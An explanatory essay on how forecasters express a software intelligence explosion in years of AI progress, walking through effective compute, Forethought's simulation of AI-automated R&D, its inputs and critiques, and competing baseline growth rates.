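# Measuring a software intelligence explosion in years of AI progress

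## What does "three years of AI progress in one year" mean?

A software intelligence explosion is a period of rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI software, with little or no growth in computing hardware. Forecasters often express its size in years of AI progress at recent rates. A typical example is *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, in which Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden judge that the explosion would probably fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

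A forecaster arrives at a figure like "three years of AI progress in one year" by estimating the factor by which a quantity called effective compute would grow in that year, then calculating how long the same growth would have taken at the pace of the last few years.

### Compute and software

AI researchers call computing power "compute". They measure the compute used in training, when a model learns from data, by counting floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that chips carry out. Developers get more compute by buying more or better chips, or by running them for longer.

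"Software" here means every source of AI progress other than more compute. Forethought lists algorithms, data (such as a cleaner collection of training texts), fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), scaffolding (ordinary programs around a model that let it use tools and work through long tasks) and techniques that improve a model's answers at the time of use. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also includes better research management. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, gives two examples of software progress: the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

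The argument for an explosion starts from AI that can do all of AI research and development (R&D) without human researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call such systems ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". ASARA would find better software, which would make AI more capable and speed up research further. Chan and colleagues explain that this loop is shorter than the one through hardware because a developer can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Diminishing returns slow this loop, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Experiments also need compute, which does not grow in this scenario. Eth and Davidson think the loop could overcome both obstacles and produce dramatically more advanced AI within months.

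### Effective compute

Recent AI progress came from both more compute and better software. To compare it with a period in which only software improves, forecasters need a common scale. They use effective compute, which is the compute developers would need to match a model's performance using algorithms from a fixed earlier date.

Suppose a laboratory trains a new model with twice the compute of its last one, using algorithms that need half as much compute for the same result. The old algorithms would have needed four times the original compute to do as well, so effective compute has grown fourfold, although actual compute only doubled. The essay from Epoch AI expresses effective compute as compute efficiency gain × training compute. Anthropic has sometimes called the efficiency gains "compute multipliers", as Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

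When compute stays fixed, only efficiency gains can raise the product. A thousandfold rise would then mean a laboratory could use its existing chips to train a model that would once have required a thousand times as many.

Because the factors get large, people count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold gain is three OOMs and a millionfold gain is six. The number of OOMs is the base-10 logarithm of the gain, so OOMs add when factors multiply.

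One weakness of the scale is that a figure for effective compute strictly holds only for models of a given size, because a software improvement may save a different proportion of compute for small models than for large ones. Epoch AI's essay describes an experiment in which a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at a training budget of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The same change of design was therefore a gain of 0.8 OOMs at the smaller budget and 1.4 at the larger.

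### Where the measure came from

The measure goes back to Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an OpenAI paper that measured algorithmic progress in image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found benchmark scores poorly suited to this, because different scores come in units that can't be converted into one another and equal gains on the same scale can differ greatly in difficulty. A rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99%, for example, is much more impressive than a rise from 89% to 94%. So they held performance constant and measured the compute needed to reach it. Their standard was AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They trained later designs until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and counted the operations this took. By 2019 the most efficient design needed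 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

In a part of the paper they call more speculative than the rest, Hernandez and Brown combined this trend with the growth in compute. The largest training runs of 2018 used 300,000 times as much compute as those of 2012, and efficiency improved 25-fold over the same period. Together, these increased effective compute 7.5 million times. (In OOMs, 5.5 from compute plus 1.4 from algorithms is 6.9.) They thought the 25-fold figure was probably too low, because a comparison that starts with AlexNet misses any earlier efficiency gains that made its level of accuracy achievable.

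In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model instead of retraining old designs. They found that better algorithms doubled effective compute about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from under four months to more than two years.

Language models, the systems that most forecasts are now about, came next. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, call one algorithm twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. They gathered about 231 models whose makers or testers had scored them on predicting text, and began from an existing scaling law:

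L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, N is the number of parameters (its adjustable values) and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year even if the actual values stay fixed. They estimated how fast algorithms improved by finding the growth rates that best fit the data. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, adding the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data gives the growth rate of effective compute.

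Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months on average, with a 90% confidence interval of around 2 to 22 months. From 2014 to 2023, that trend implies a gain of about 22,000 times from algorithms. Compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute rose about 22 billion times, or 10.3 OOMs. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain. The estimate also covers only a model's main training run, so it omits fine-tuning and the other later improvements that forecasters count as software.

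### From a gain to a number of years

To turn OOMs into years, a forecaster has to choose a baseline rate, meaning the factor by which effective compute grew each year in some recent period. If effective compute grows by a factor b every year, then after t years it has grown by b^t. Setting b^t equal to the gain from the explosion and solving for t gives the conversion:

years of progress = OOMs of effective compute ÷ log₁₀(baseline rate)

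Forethought uses a baseline of 10x a year, though other estimates of the recent rate differ. A thousandfold gain is three OOMs, and dividing that by log₁₀(10), which is one, gives three years. The number of OOMs equals the number of years only at a baseline of 10x a year. This simplifies the arithmetic but makes the choice of baseline easy to overlook.

The formula treats equal ratios of effective compute as equal progress, so going from 1 unit to 10 counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Forethought justifies this by assuming that each further doubling will improve AI as much as doublings have in recent years.

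A year of overall AI progress is the amount that compute and software together produced in one baseline year, and a year of software progress is the part of it that came from software. In a software intelligence explosion with fixed compute, all progress comes from software, so three years of overall progress require more than three years of software progress. They require six if software supplied half of recent overall progress, as Forethought assumes.

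### Size, speed and duration

"Three years of AI progress in one year" means that AI advances as much in one calendar year as it would in three years at the baseline rate. The size of an explosion is the total progress it brings, measured in years at the baseline rate. Its speed is the number of those years of progress made per calendar year, and its duration is how long it lasts in calendar time. Size equals average speed multiplied by duration.

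Three years of AI progress in twelve months is an average speed of three times the baseline rate. If the same progress took only four months, the average speed would be nine times the baseline rate. An explosion can also be very fast but small. If AI advanced at twelve times the baseline rate for one month and then stalled because researchers had run out of software improvements, the total would be one year of progress. A decade at only twice the baseline rate would produce twenty years of progress.

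Forethought treats how fast progress becomes and how much of it occurs before the explosion ends as separate questions. A forecast for the fastest single year gives the average speed over that year, but not the peak speed within it. It also gives only a lower bound on total progress, since rapid progress may have begun earlier or may continue afterwards. Three years of progress in one year leaves AI two years ahead of the old trend, because one of the three would have happened anyway.

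Some claims are only about the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues consider a scenario in which AI R&D is fully automated, research effort keeps producing progress at the rates economists have estimated from past AI progress, and no other bottleneck appears. In that scenario, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The total amount of progress would also depend on how long AI kept advancing at that pace.

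### Why forecasters use the unit

The obvious alternative is to forecast test scores, but tests stop being useful once AI systems do well on them. Hernandez and Brown noted that computers took 15 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 7 years on ImageNet, and 9 months on the language benchmark GLUE. An intelligence explosion would begin at about the point where AI matches the best human researchers, and beyond that point people would struggle even to write the questions. A forecaster who uses effective compute can predict a thousandfold gain without naming a test the resulting systems would pass. But nobody can check such a figure directly, because that would require training an old design with a thousand times the compute of the largest existing models.

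Years are also meaningful to readers who don't know what a floating-point operation is, because they remember what recent years brought. Forethought reminds them that three years separated GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, from ChatGPT, and that another three separated the model behind ChatGPT from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) also uses recent progress as a reference point. In this pilot survey, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) about a more than threefold increase in the rate of AI progress. They described this as the improvements of the past three years, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, happening every year. The description is vivid, but its meaning depends on the date, because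 "the past three years" covers different advances at the end of 2026 than it did in August 2025.

The unit has spread well beyond the specialists who model intelligence explosions. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Anthropic uses a similar comparison in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets a threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Forecasters would call this two years of progress in one. Cotra reads METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)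 as evidence that the company has already crossed the threshold.

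## How did one forecast arrive at its number of years?

Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit at least ten. Davidson and Houlden calculated these chances with a simulation whose rules fill about four lines of code. Most of their work went into choosing its four inputs, and the forecast depends heavily on those choices.

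### The scenario

The simulation begins when an AI developer starts using ASARA for its own research. Automating research could mean replacing each person with one slightly better AI system or with a million much better ones, so Forethought defines ASARA as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the labour that goes into AI research by 900.

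In the forecast, the developer's compute stays constant from then on, and nobody pauses the work to understand new developments, check that they are safe or assess legal risks. Leaving out pauses makes the predicted progress faster, while holding compute fixed makes it slower, since developers would probably keep adding chips. Forethought has also published a calculator for the case where compute keeps growing exponentially after automation.

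### The feedback loop as an equation

Economists have a standard equation that relates research effort to technological progress, and Forethought adapts it to AI software. Without its constants, it has three parts (the sign ∝ means "is proportional to"):

improvement in S per unit of time ∝ R^λ × S^(1−β)

R ∝ L^α × C^(1−α)

L ∝ S

S is the level of software, L is research labour and C is the compute available for experiments. R combines labour and compute into one research input, and α sets how much labour matters relative to compute. The exponent λ is less than one because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's efforts. β reflects how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The last line describes the feedback from software to labour. AI does all the research, so software that is twice as good supplies twice the labour.

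Suppose software has just doubled while compute has stayed the same. The extra labour multiplies the growth rate of software by 2^(λα), and the greater difficulty of finding improvements divides it by 2^β. If λα is larger than β, the next doubling takes less time than the last. Davidson and Houlden define p as λα and r as λα/β, which gives the rule that the simulation applies again and again:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

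In the forecast, r is the returns to software R&D, meaning the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The parameter p determines how quickly the pace changes.

Forethought's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so p is 0.3 and r is 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 3.4% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took 11 days and this slight acceleration continued forever, all the doubling times would add up to about 11 months, by which point software would, absurdly, be infinitely good.

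To prevent this, Davidson and Houlden set a limit on how good software can get. They lower r by the same amount at every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit and progress stops. Progress accelerates only while r is above 1, so it starts to slow long before software reaches the limit. They acknowledge that this steady decline in r could be too aggressive or too conservative.

### The four inputs

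Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from a range:

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial software speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software R&D (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of overall progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Parallel-labour exponent (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Every value in the range is equally likely for the distance to the limit. For the other inputs, two intervals are equally likely if their endpoints have the same ratio, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

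The initial speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold rise in labour because experiments still need compute. Forethought drew on several estimates of this speed-up. Five AI researchers, asked directly, thought ASARA would make overall progress 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden doubled this to 10 for software alone because they assumed half of recent progress came from software. When the same researchers estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28.

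Other estimates come from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. One is based on interviews with researchers, who expected their progress to be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. This implied that ASARA would speed up software progress by a factor of 21. A separate assessment of individual sources of speed-up gave a factor of 5 for AI that is superhuman only at coding and 417 for AI that is superhuman at research as a whole.

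In the equation, thinking 30 times faster multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by 30^0.3, or 2.8, for a combined factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives.

For r, they began with Epoch AI's data on computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They then made five adjustments:

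| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and similar methods bring further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse in the years before ASARA | 1.2 |

The evidence for these adjustments varies in quality. Forethought based the cut from 3 to 1.7 on the ratio between two measured doubling times for efficiency in computer vision: nine months, and the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found when they held performance fixed. For the rise from 1.4 to 2.8, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden used 2. If they had used 1.7, the final median would have been about 1.0, the borderline between acceleration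 and slowdown. They write that they know of no good evidence about the value of λ, which p depends on.

### How far software could improve

The distance to the limit is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden estimate it using human learning as a halfway mark. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, 30 years of learning take about 10^24 operations. They suppose that a developer trains ASARA with 10^28 operations, which makes human learning 4 OOMs more efficient than that training. Because both figures are uncertain, they use a range of 2 to 6 OOMs for this gap.

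They then list ways in which AI could learn more efficiently than people do:

| Improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data relative to the size of the brain | 10x to 100,000x |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3x to 10x |
| Data of better quality | 3x to 300x |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3x to 100x |
| Pushing further the differences that make some people more able | 3x to 10x |
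| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3x to 30x |
| Better coordination between AI systems | 3x to 10x |

The largest entry comes from research on language models, which suggests training on about 20 pieces of text for each parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections, which Davidson and Houlden treat as its parameters, but it takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years if it handles one per second. By that standard people learn from far too little data, possibly because human lives are too short to take in enough. Davidson and Houlden caution that the same rule may not hold for brains.

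Multiplying the estimates together gives about 4 OOMs at the low end and about 14 at the high end. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they reduced it to 10. Adding the gap between ASARA and human learning gives 6 to 16 OOMs, or 6 to 16 years of overall progress at their baseline of 10x a year.

Gains of this size have little precedent in AI. The biggest improvement cited in the forecast is a 2-OOM rise over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2. However, that figure measures how much less compute developers need to reproduce an old result, while the distance to the limit concerns how much better a model they could train with the same compute. The second kind of gain may have more room to grow, since developers can't train a capable model with almost no compute, however good their methods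 are.

### A worked example

Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so a normal year brings four doublings. With the median speed-up of 8, a doubling takes about 11 days. At that pace, software would double 32 times in a year, which is eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress.

In the simulation, when r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero, progress is fastest a sixth of the way to the limit, where r passes 1. One year of overall progress corresponds to eight software doublings, so a limit 11 years away is 88 doublings away. Progress is therefore fastest after about 15 doublings, when software is improving only about 30% faster than at the start. After about 28 doublings, the pace is back to its starting level, and it continues to fall.

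With all four inputs at their medians, the first year brings about 4.4 years of overall progress. The initial speed-up alone would bring four, so the self-reinforcing loop adds little during that year. The result comes mostly from the estimate of how much ASARA would help when first deployed.

### The results

Forethought reports how often the simulated explosions reached three and ten years of overall progress:

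| Overall progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously, which is why their headline figures are 60% and 20%.

The inputs explain the 57%. At a constant pace, three years of overall progress in one year requires a software speed-up of 6, and about 60% of the draws for the initial speed-up are higher than that. When r is above 1, some draws that start below 6 still reach three years of progress within the year, and when r is below 1, some that start above 6 fall short. These effects roughly cancel out because the range for r is split fairly evenly around 1.

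Reaching ten years of progress depends much more on acceleration. At a constant pace, it would require a speed-up of 20, which only about one draw in six exceeds. A run that starts more slowly needs r above 1, which occurs in about 58% of draws. Every run also needs a limit more than ten years of progress away, which occurs in 60%. Both conditions hold in about 35% of draws, but many of those runs slow down too much as they approach the limit. The ten-year result is therefore sensitive to the limit, which is the most speculative input. When Davidson raised the top of the limit's range by six OOMs, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by around ten percentage points, while the chance of three years hardly changed.

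Successful explosions also tend to be abrupt. Of the runs that achieved three years of progress within a year, nearly three quarters did so within four months.

Forethought concludes that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change of paradigm. The simulation could not have produced a 30-fold speed-up over a year, because no draw puts the limit more than 16 years of progress away. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*. They translate that forecast into about ten years of progress in 13 months.

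### Retraining and a gradual start

Many software improvements help only once developers train a new model. If software improved very quickly, training runs lasting months would slow further progress. Forethought tested a version in which developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, the length of a training run must halve. If software previously had to double N times before the pace doubled, it now has to double N + 1 times.

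Including retraining made almost no difference in this comparison. The chance of three years of AI progress in one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year was 19% with it and 17% without. Retraining slows the acceleration, but it also softens the later slowdown because developers can let training runs become longer again.

The result depends on the assumption that training runs can keep getting shorter. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected "generation time", the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Growth can head towards infinity at a definite date only if generation time rapidly approaches zero. In the retraining version, Davidson and Houlden assume that it does whenever progress accelerates without limit. If training could never take less than, say, two weeks, the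 fastest scenarios would be slower than their results suggest.

In the main simulation, ASARA also arrives all at once. In practice, weaker AI would speed up research beforehand and use up some of the easy improvements. Forethought tested this with a version in which the speed-up builds over five years, and ten years of progress in one year became more likely. The main version uses a lower r to allow for progress made before ASARA. The gradual version simulates that progress directly, so Davidson and Houlden removed the allowance, which raised the likelihood more than the slower start reduced it. They consider both versions consistent with their overall conclusion.

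### Two meanings of a software doubling

The 88 doublings in the worked example depend on what counts as a doubling of software, and Forethought uses two measures. It estimates the distance to the limit in training efficiency, meaning how much less compute it takes to train a model of a given ability. Eleven orders of magnitude of training efficiency are about 37 doublings. In the equation, however, software doubles when it improves by the equivalent of letting the developer run twice as many copies of its AI in parallel.

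Davidson and Houlden treat one doubling of training efficiency as worth about two doublings of parallel copies, because a developer can use the gain to train a more capable model, which is more useful than extra copies of the old one. They therefore say that software doubled every three months when training efficiency doubled every six. Likewise, they count 37 doublings of training efficiency as about 73 software doublings.

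A footnote in the paper converts the distance to the limit from years into doublings, using four doublings of effective compute per year, which gives 44 doublings for the median distance of 11 years. If the simulation treated these as software doublings, the limit would be only 5.5 years of overall progress away in the median case and 8 years away at most. No run could then have reached ten years, but 18% did. The simulation therefore probably uses eight software doublings per year, or 88 in the median case. The paper never states this conversion, so the published results are the best evidence for it.

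The choice moderately affects the forecast for three years and strongly affects the forecast for ten. With the other inputs at their medians, the first year brings about 4.4 years of progress if the limit is 88 doublings away, 4.1 if it is 73, and roughly 3 if it is 44 or 37.

The remaining gap between 73 and 88 comes from an inconsistency in the baseline. Training efficiency that doubles every six months grows 4x a year. If software supplied half of all progress, compute must have supplied another 4x, for a total of 16x a year. Forethought uses 10x a year to convert OOMs into years. At 16x, 6 to 16 OOMs amount to about 5 to 13 years of progress, and ten years would be possible in about 40% of draws instead of 60%.

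Counting better AI as more copies is also questionable. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little. Researchers have little data on how many extra workers equal a given increase in intelligence. The returns to intelligence might be very high, which would raise r. But r might be lower if it measured growth in intelligence instead of efficiency, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

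### Are the numbers too precise?

In the online discussion of Forethought's paper, one commenter objected that the model is far more detailed than the knowledge behind its inputs. The commenter asked, for example, why better learning algorithms should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million times. Known physical limits barely constrain the answer, and other inputs rest on guesses by a handful of laboratory employees. The commenter worried that the equations and random draws would lead readers to think the forecast had much more evidence behind it than it did.

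Davidson replied that the model is very simple and that the paper is long because he and Houlden tried to estimate each input in several ways. Writing the assumptions as code lets other people change them and see how the results change. He defended some of the evidence about the size of an explosion, including evidence that r may already be below 1. He noted that ten OOMs would be a very large gain compared with past improvements in machine learning, so returns could well fall below 1 along the way.

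But he agreed with much of the criticism of the limit. He called the entry for fundamental improvements in learning "especially ungrounded" and said he got such figures by asking various people to guess. He said the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulation, and that a wider range would give more probability to very dramatic explosions. After the exchange, Davidson removed the word "exactly" from the paper's stated aim of evaluating exactly how dramatic the explosion would be. He also added warnings that guesswork and subjective judgement strongly influence the results.

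The objection weakens the 20% figure much more than the 60% figure. The 60% figure is for three years of progress, which is well short of even the nearest limit in the range, so a poor estimate of the limit has little effect on it. Errors in the initial speed-up and in r affect it more.

### Forecasts of a much smaller explosion

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop the explosion before it produced even one year of progress. Their argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Forethought assumes an elasticity of 1 between research labour and compute. At that value, 900 times as much labour increases the research input 30-fold when α is 0.5, and more labour always increases it further.

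If the elasticity is below 1, scarce compute eventually caps what extra labour can achieve. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They say this would be enough to end a software explosion after less than one OOM of efficiency gains, which is less than one year of overall progress at Forethought's baseline. With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weight on labour and compute, even unlimited labour could increase the research input only about fivefold.

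Nobody knows whether the figure for factories applies to AI research. Epoch AI acknowledges that there is no good estimate for AI and that an elasticity of 1 or more is possible. Erdil and Barnett add that compute for experiments and AI software have both grown unusually fast, by a factor of around 3 to 4 a year, which suggests that experiments matter. They also observed in 2025 that automating much of the programming in research had not caused a dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's October 2026 assessment as showing that overall progress at Anthropic has since at least doubled in speed. But Anthropic's compute was not fixed during that time, so the speedup is weak evidence of how far software could advance without more compute.

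Even with an elasticity of 1, compute could be a bigger obstacle than Davidson and Houlden assume. Ho and Whitfill estimate r for several kinds of AI, with uncertainty extending well above and below 1. They then consider the case where AI supplies more and more labour but compute stays fixed. Leading laboratories spend about two thirds of their research money on compute, so Ho and Whitfill give labour a weight of one third. This divides their estimates of r by three, which puts all the central values below 1.

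Forethought adjusted much less for the same problem when it lowered r from 4 to 3. If Davidson and Houlden had divided by three at that step, their median r would have ended up near 0.5. With the other inputs at their medians, the first year after ASARA would then produce roughly 1.3 years of overall progress, so AI would improve only slightly faster than before.

Ho and Whitfill also question extrapolating the equation this far. Economists designed it for economies in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year, but in an intelligence explosion those inputs would grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation also sets no hard limit on how much research can happen at once, although some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Ho and Whitfill would prefer direct tests, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they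 improve the software.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress very quickly compared with nearly any other technology. His multiple measures the loop's strength, so it doesn't convert directly to OOMs or years. If strength means roughly the same thing as r, his estimate corresponds to an r of about 0.1 to 0.2, well below the bottom of Forethought's range, 0.4.

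## How much effective compute is one year worth?

Forecasters use baseline growth rates for effective compute that range from 10x to 35x a year, so one year of overall AI progress is worth between 1.0 and 1.5 OOMs. A millionfold gain could therefore count as anywhere from four to six years of progress. Forecasters disagree mostly about software, because its growth is much harder to measure than the growth of compute.

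### The baselines in use

A baseline is the yearly growth in compute multiplied by the yearly growth in software efficiency. Forethought's 10x a year is at the bottom of the range. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the same figure. It estimates that compute per dollar grows 1.5x a year, spending on computing hardware 2.5x, and algorithmic efficiency 3x. Multiplying the three gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10 as a conservative estimate. It adds that the true rate may be higher and may be rising.

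Ryan Greenblatt uses about 15x a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, for effective compute growth in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He doesn't break the figure down, but if training compute grew 4x to 5x a year, software would account for the remaining 3x to 4x.

A forecast from May 2025, prepared for an update of the timelines in *AI 2027*, implies a baseline of about 28x a year, which is 4.5x from compute times 6.3x from software. The software figure began as a rough average of about 4x across several kinds of measurement. Those measurements tend to miss improvements that save more compute in larger training runs, so the forecast increased software growth by a third on a logarithmic scale, from about 4x to 6.3x.

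The highest of these baselines comes from the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which puts average growth from 2018 to 2024 at roughly 35x a year. Anthropic multiplied 4.2x for compute, 2.8x for algorithms and 3x for "post-training enhancements", which developers make after a model's main training run. The 3x is an informal estimate, and Epoch AI points out that Anthropic gives no reasoning for it. Without it, the baseline would be about 12x a year.

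| Baseline | Compute | Software | Effective compute per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | 3.75x | 3x | 10x (rounded down) | 1.0 |
| Redwood Research | – | – | 15x | 1.2 |
| Update to *AI 2027* | 4.5x | 6.3x | 28x | 1.4 |
| Anthropic | 4.2x | 8.4x | 35x | 1.5 |

The estimates for compute are close together. Even 4x and 5x a year differ by only 0.1 OOMs, while Genewein and colleagues' software figure differs from Anthropic's by more than four times that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives about 5x a year for the compute in the largest training runs and 2x to 6x for algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying these gives a baseline between 10x and 30x a year, a range that includes every figure in the table except Anthropic's.

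### Why 25x a year measures something else

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a growth rate of 25x a year for "AI research effort", meaning the amount of research that all the world's AI systems could do together. This rate could be mistaken for another baseline.

They start from effective training compute, which they say grows by more than 10x a year (4.5x from compute and 3x from algorithms). They assume developers use the whole gain to reduce the compute needed to run AI, so that each year the same chips can run ten times as many systems of the same ability. The compute available for running AI also grows about 2.5x a year, so the number of systems, or "AI population", grows 25x a year.

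A baseline for effective training compute should exclude the factor of 2.5, because extra chips for running AI provide more workers but don't improve the best model. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, effective training compute grows more than 10x a year, or more than 30x with Anthropic's informal estimate of 3x for post-training enhancements. Including those enhancements would also raise the growth of AI research effort from 25x to 75x.

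It is also uncertain whether better training reduces the compute needed to run models. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite falling prices as evidence that it does. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens (pieces of text) with a GPT-3.5 model, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. But prices also fall because chips improve and companies compete. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate the part due to algorithms at about 3x a year for models that anyone can download.

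A footnote in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper supports the same conclusion. It describes a scaling result in which halving the cost of running a model takes four times as much effective training compute. A 10x gain in training would make a model only about 3x cheaper to run, and the AI population would grow about 8x a year instead of 25x. But MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out the benefit of making each AI smarter, which they think could matter more than adding copies.

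### Estimates of software progress

Most of these baselines draw on the finding by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that software for language models improved about 3x a year. Their data ended in 2023 and covered only the main training run. Epoch AI now gives this estimate a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 64x, wider than the original because it uses updated data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results to cover newer models. Since any single test soon becomes too easy, they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty:

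score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Fitting this equation to all the scores at once puts every model on the same scale, even models that never took the same test.

They then separated the effect of compute from the effect of software:

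C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation were trained with the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. Matching that rise through compute alone would mean multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

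The estimate of k comes from only 12 models, and a small change in k greatly changes the estimate of software growth. If compute contributes less to capability, software must account for more of the improvement. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives software growth of 4x a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives 20x. The full range, including statistical uncertainty, is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best software at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9x.

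The highest figures come from choosing a level of capability, finding the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and calculating how fast that minimum fell. Epoch AI lists an estimate of this kind by Scher, with a median of 16x a year and an overall best guess of 20x (80% interval 2x to 200x). *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3x to 60x for the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

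A few unusual models can badly distort this method's estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. Epoch AI treats such results as outliers, but they show how little data some of the trend lines are based on.

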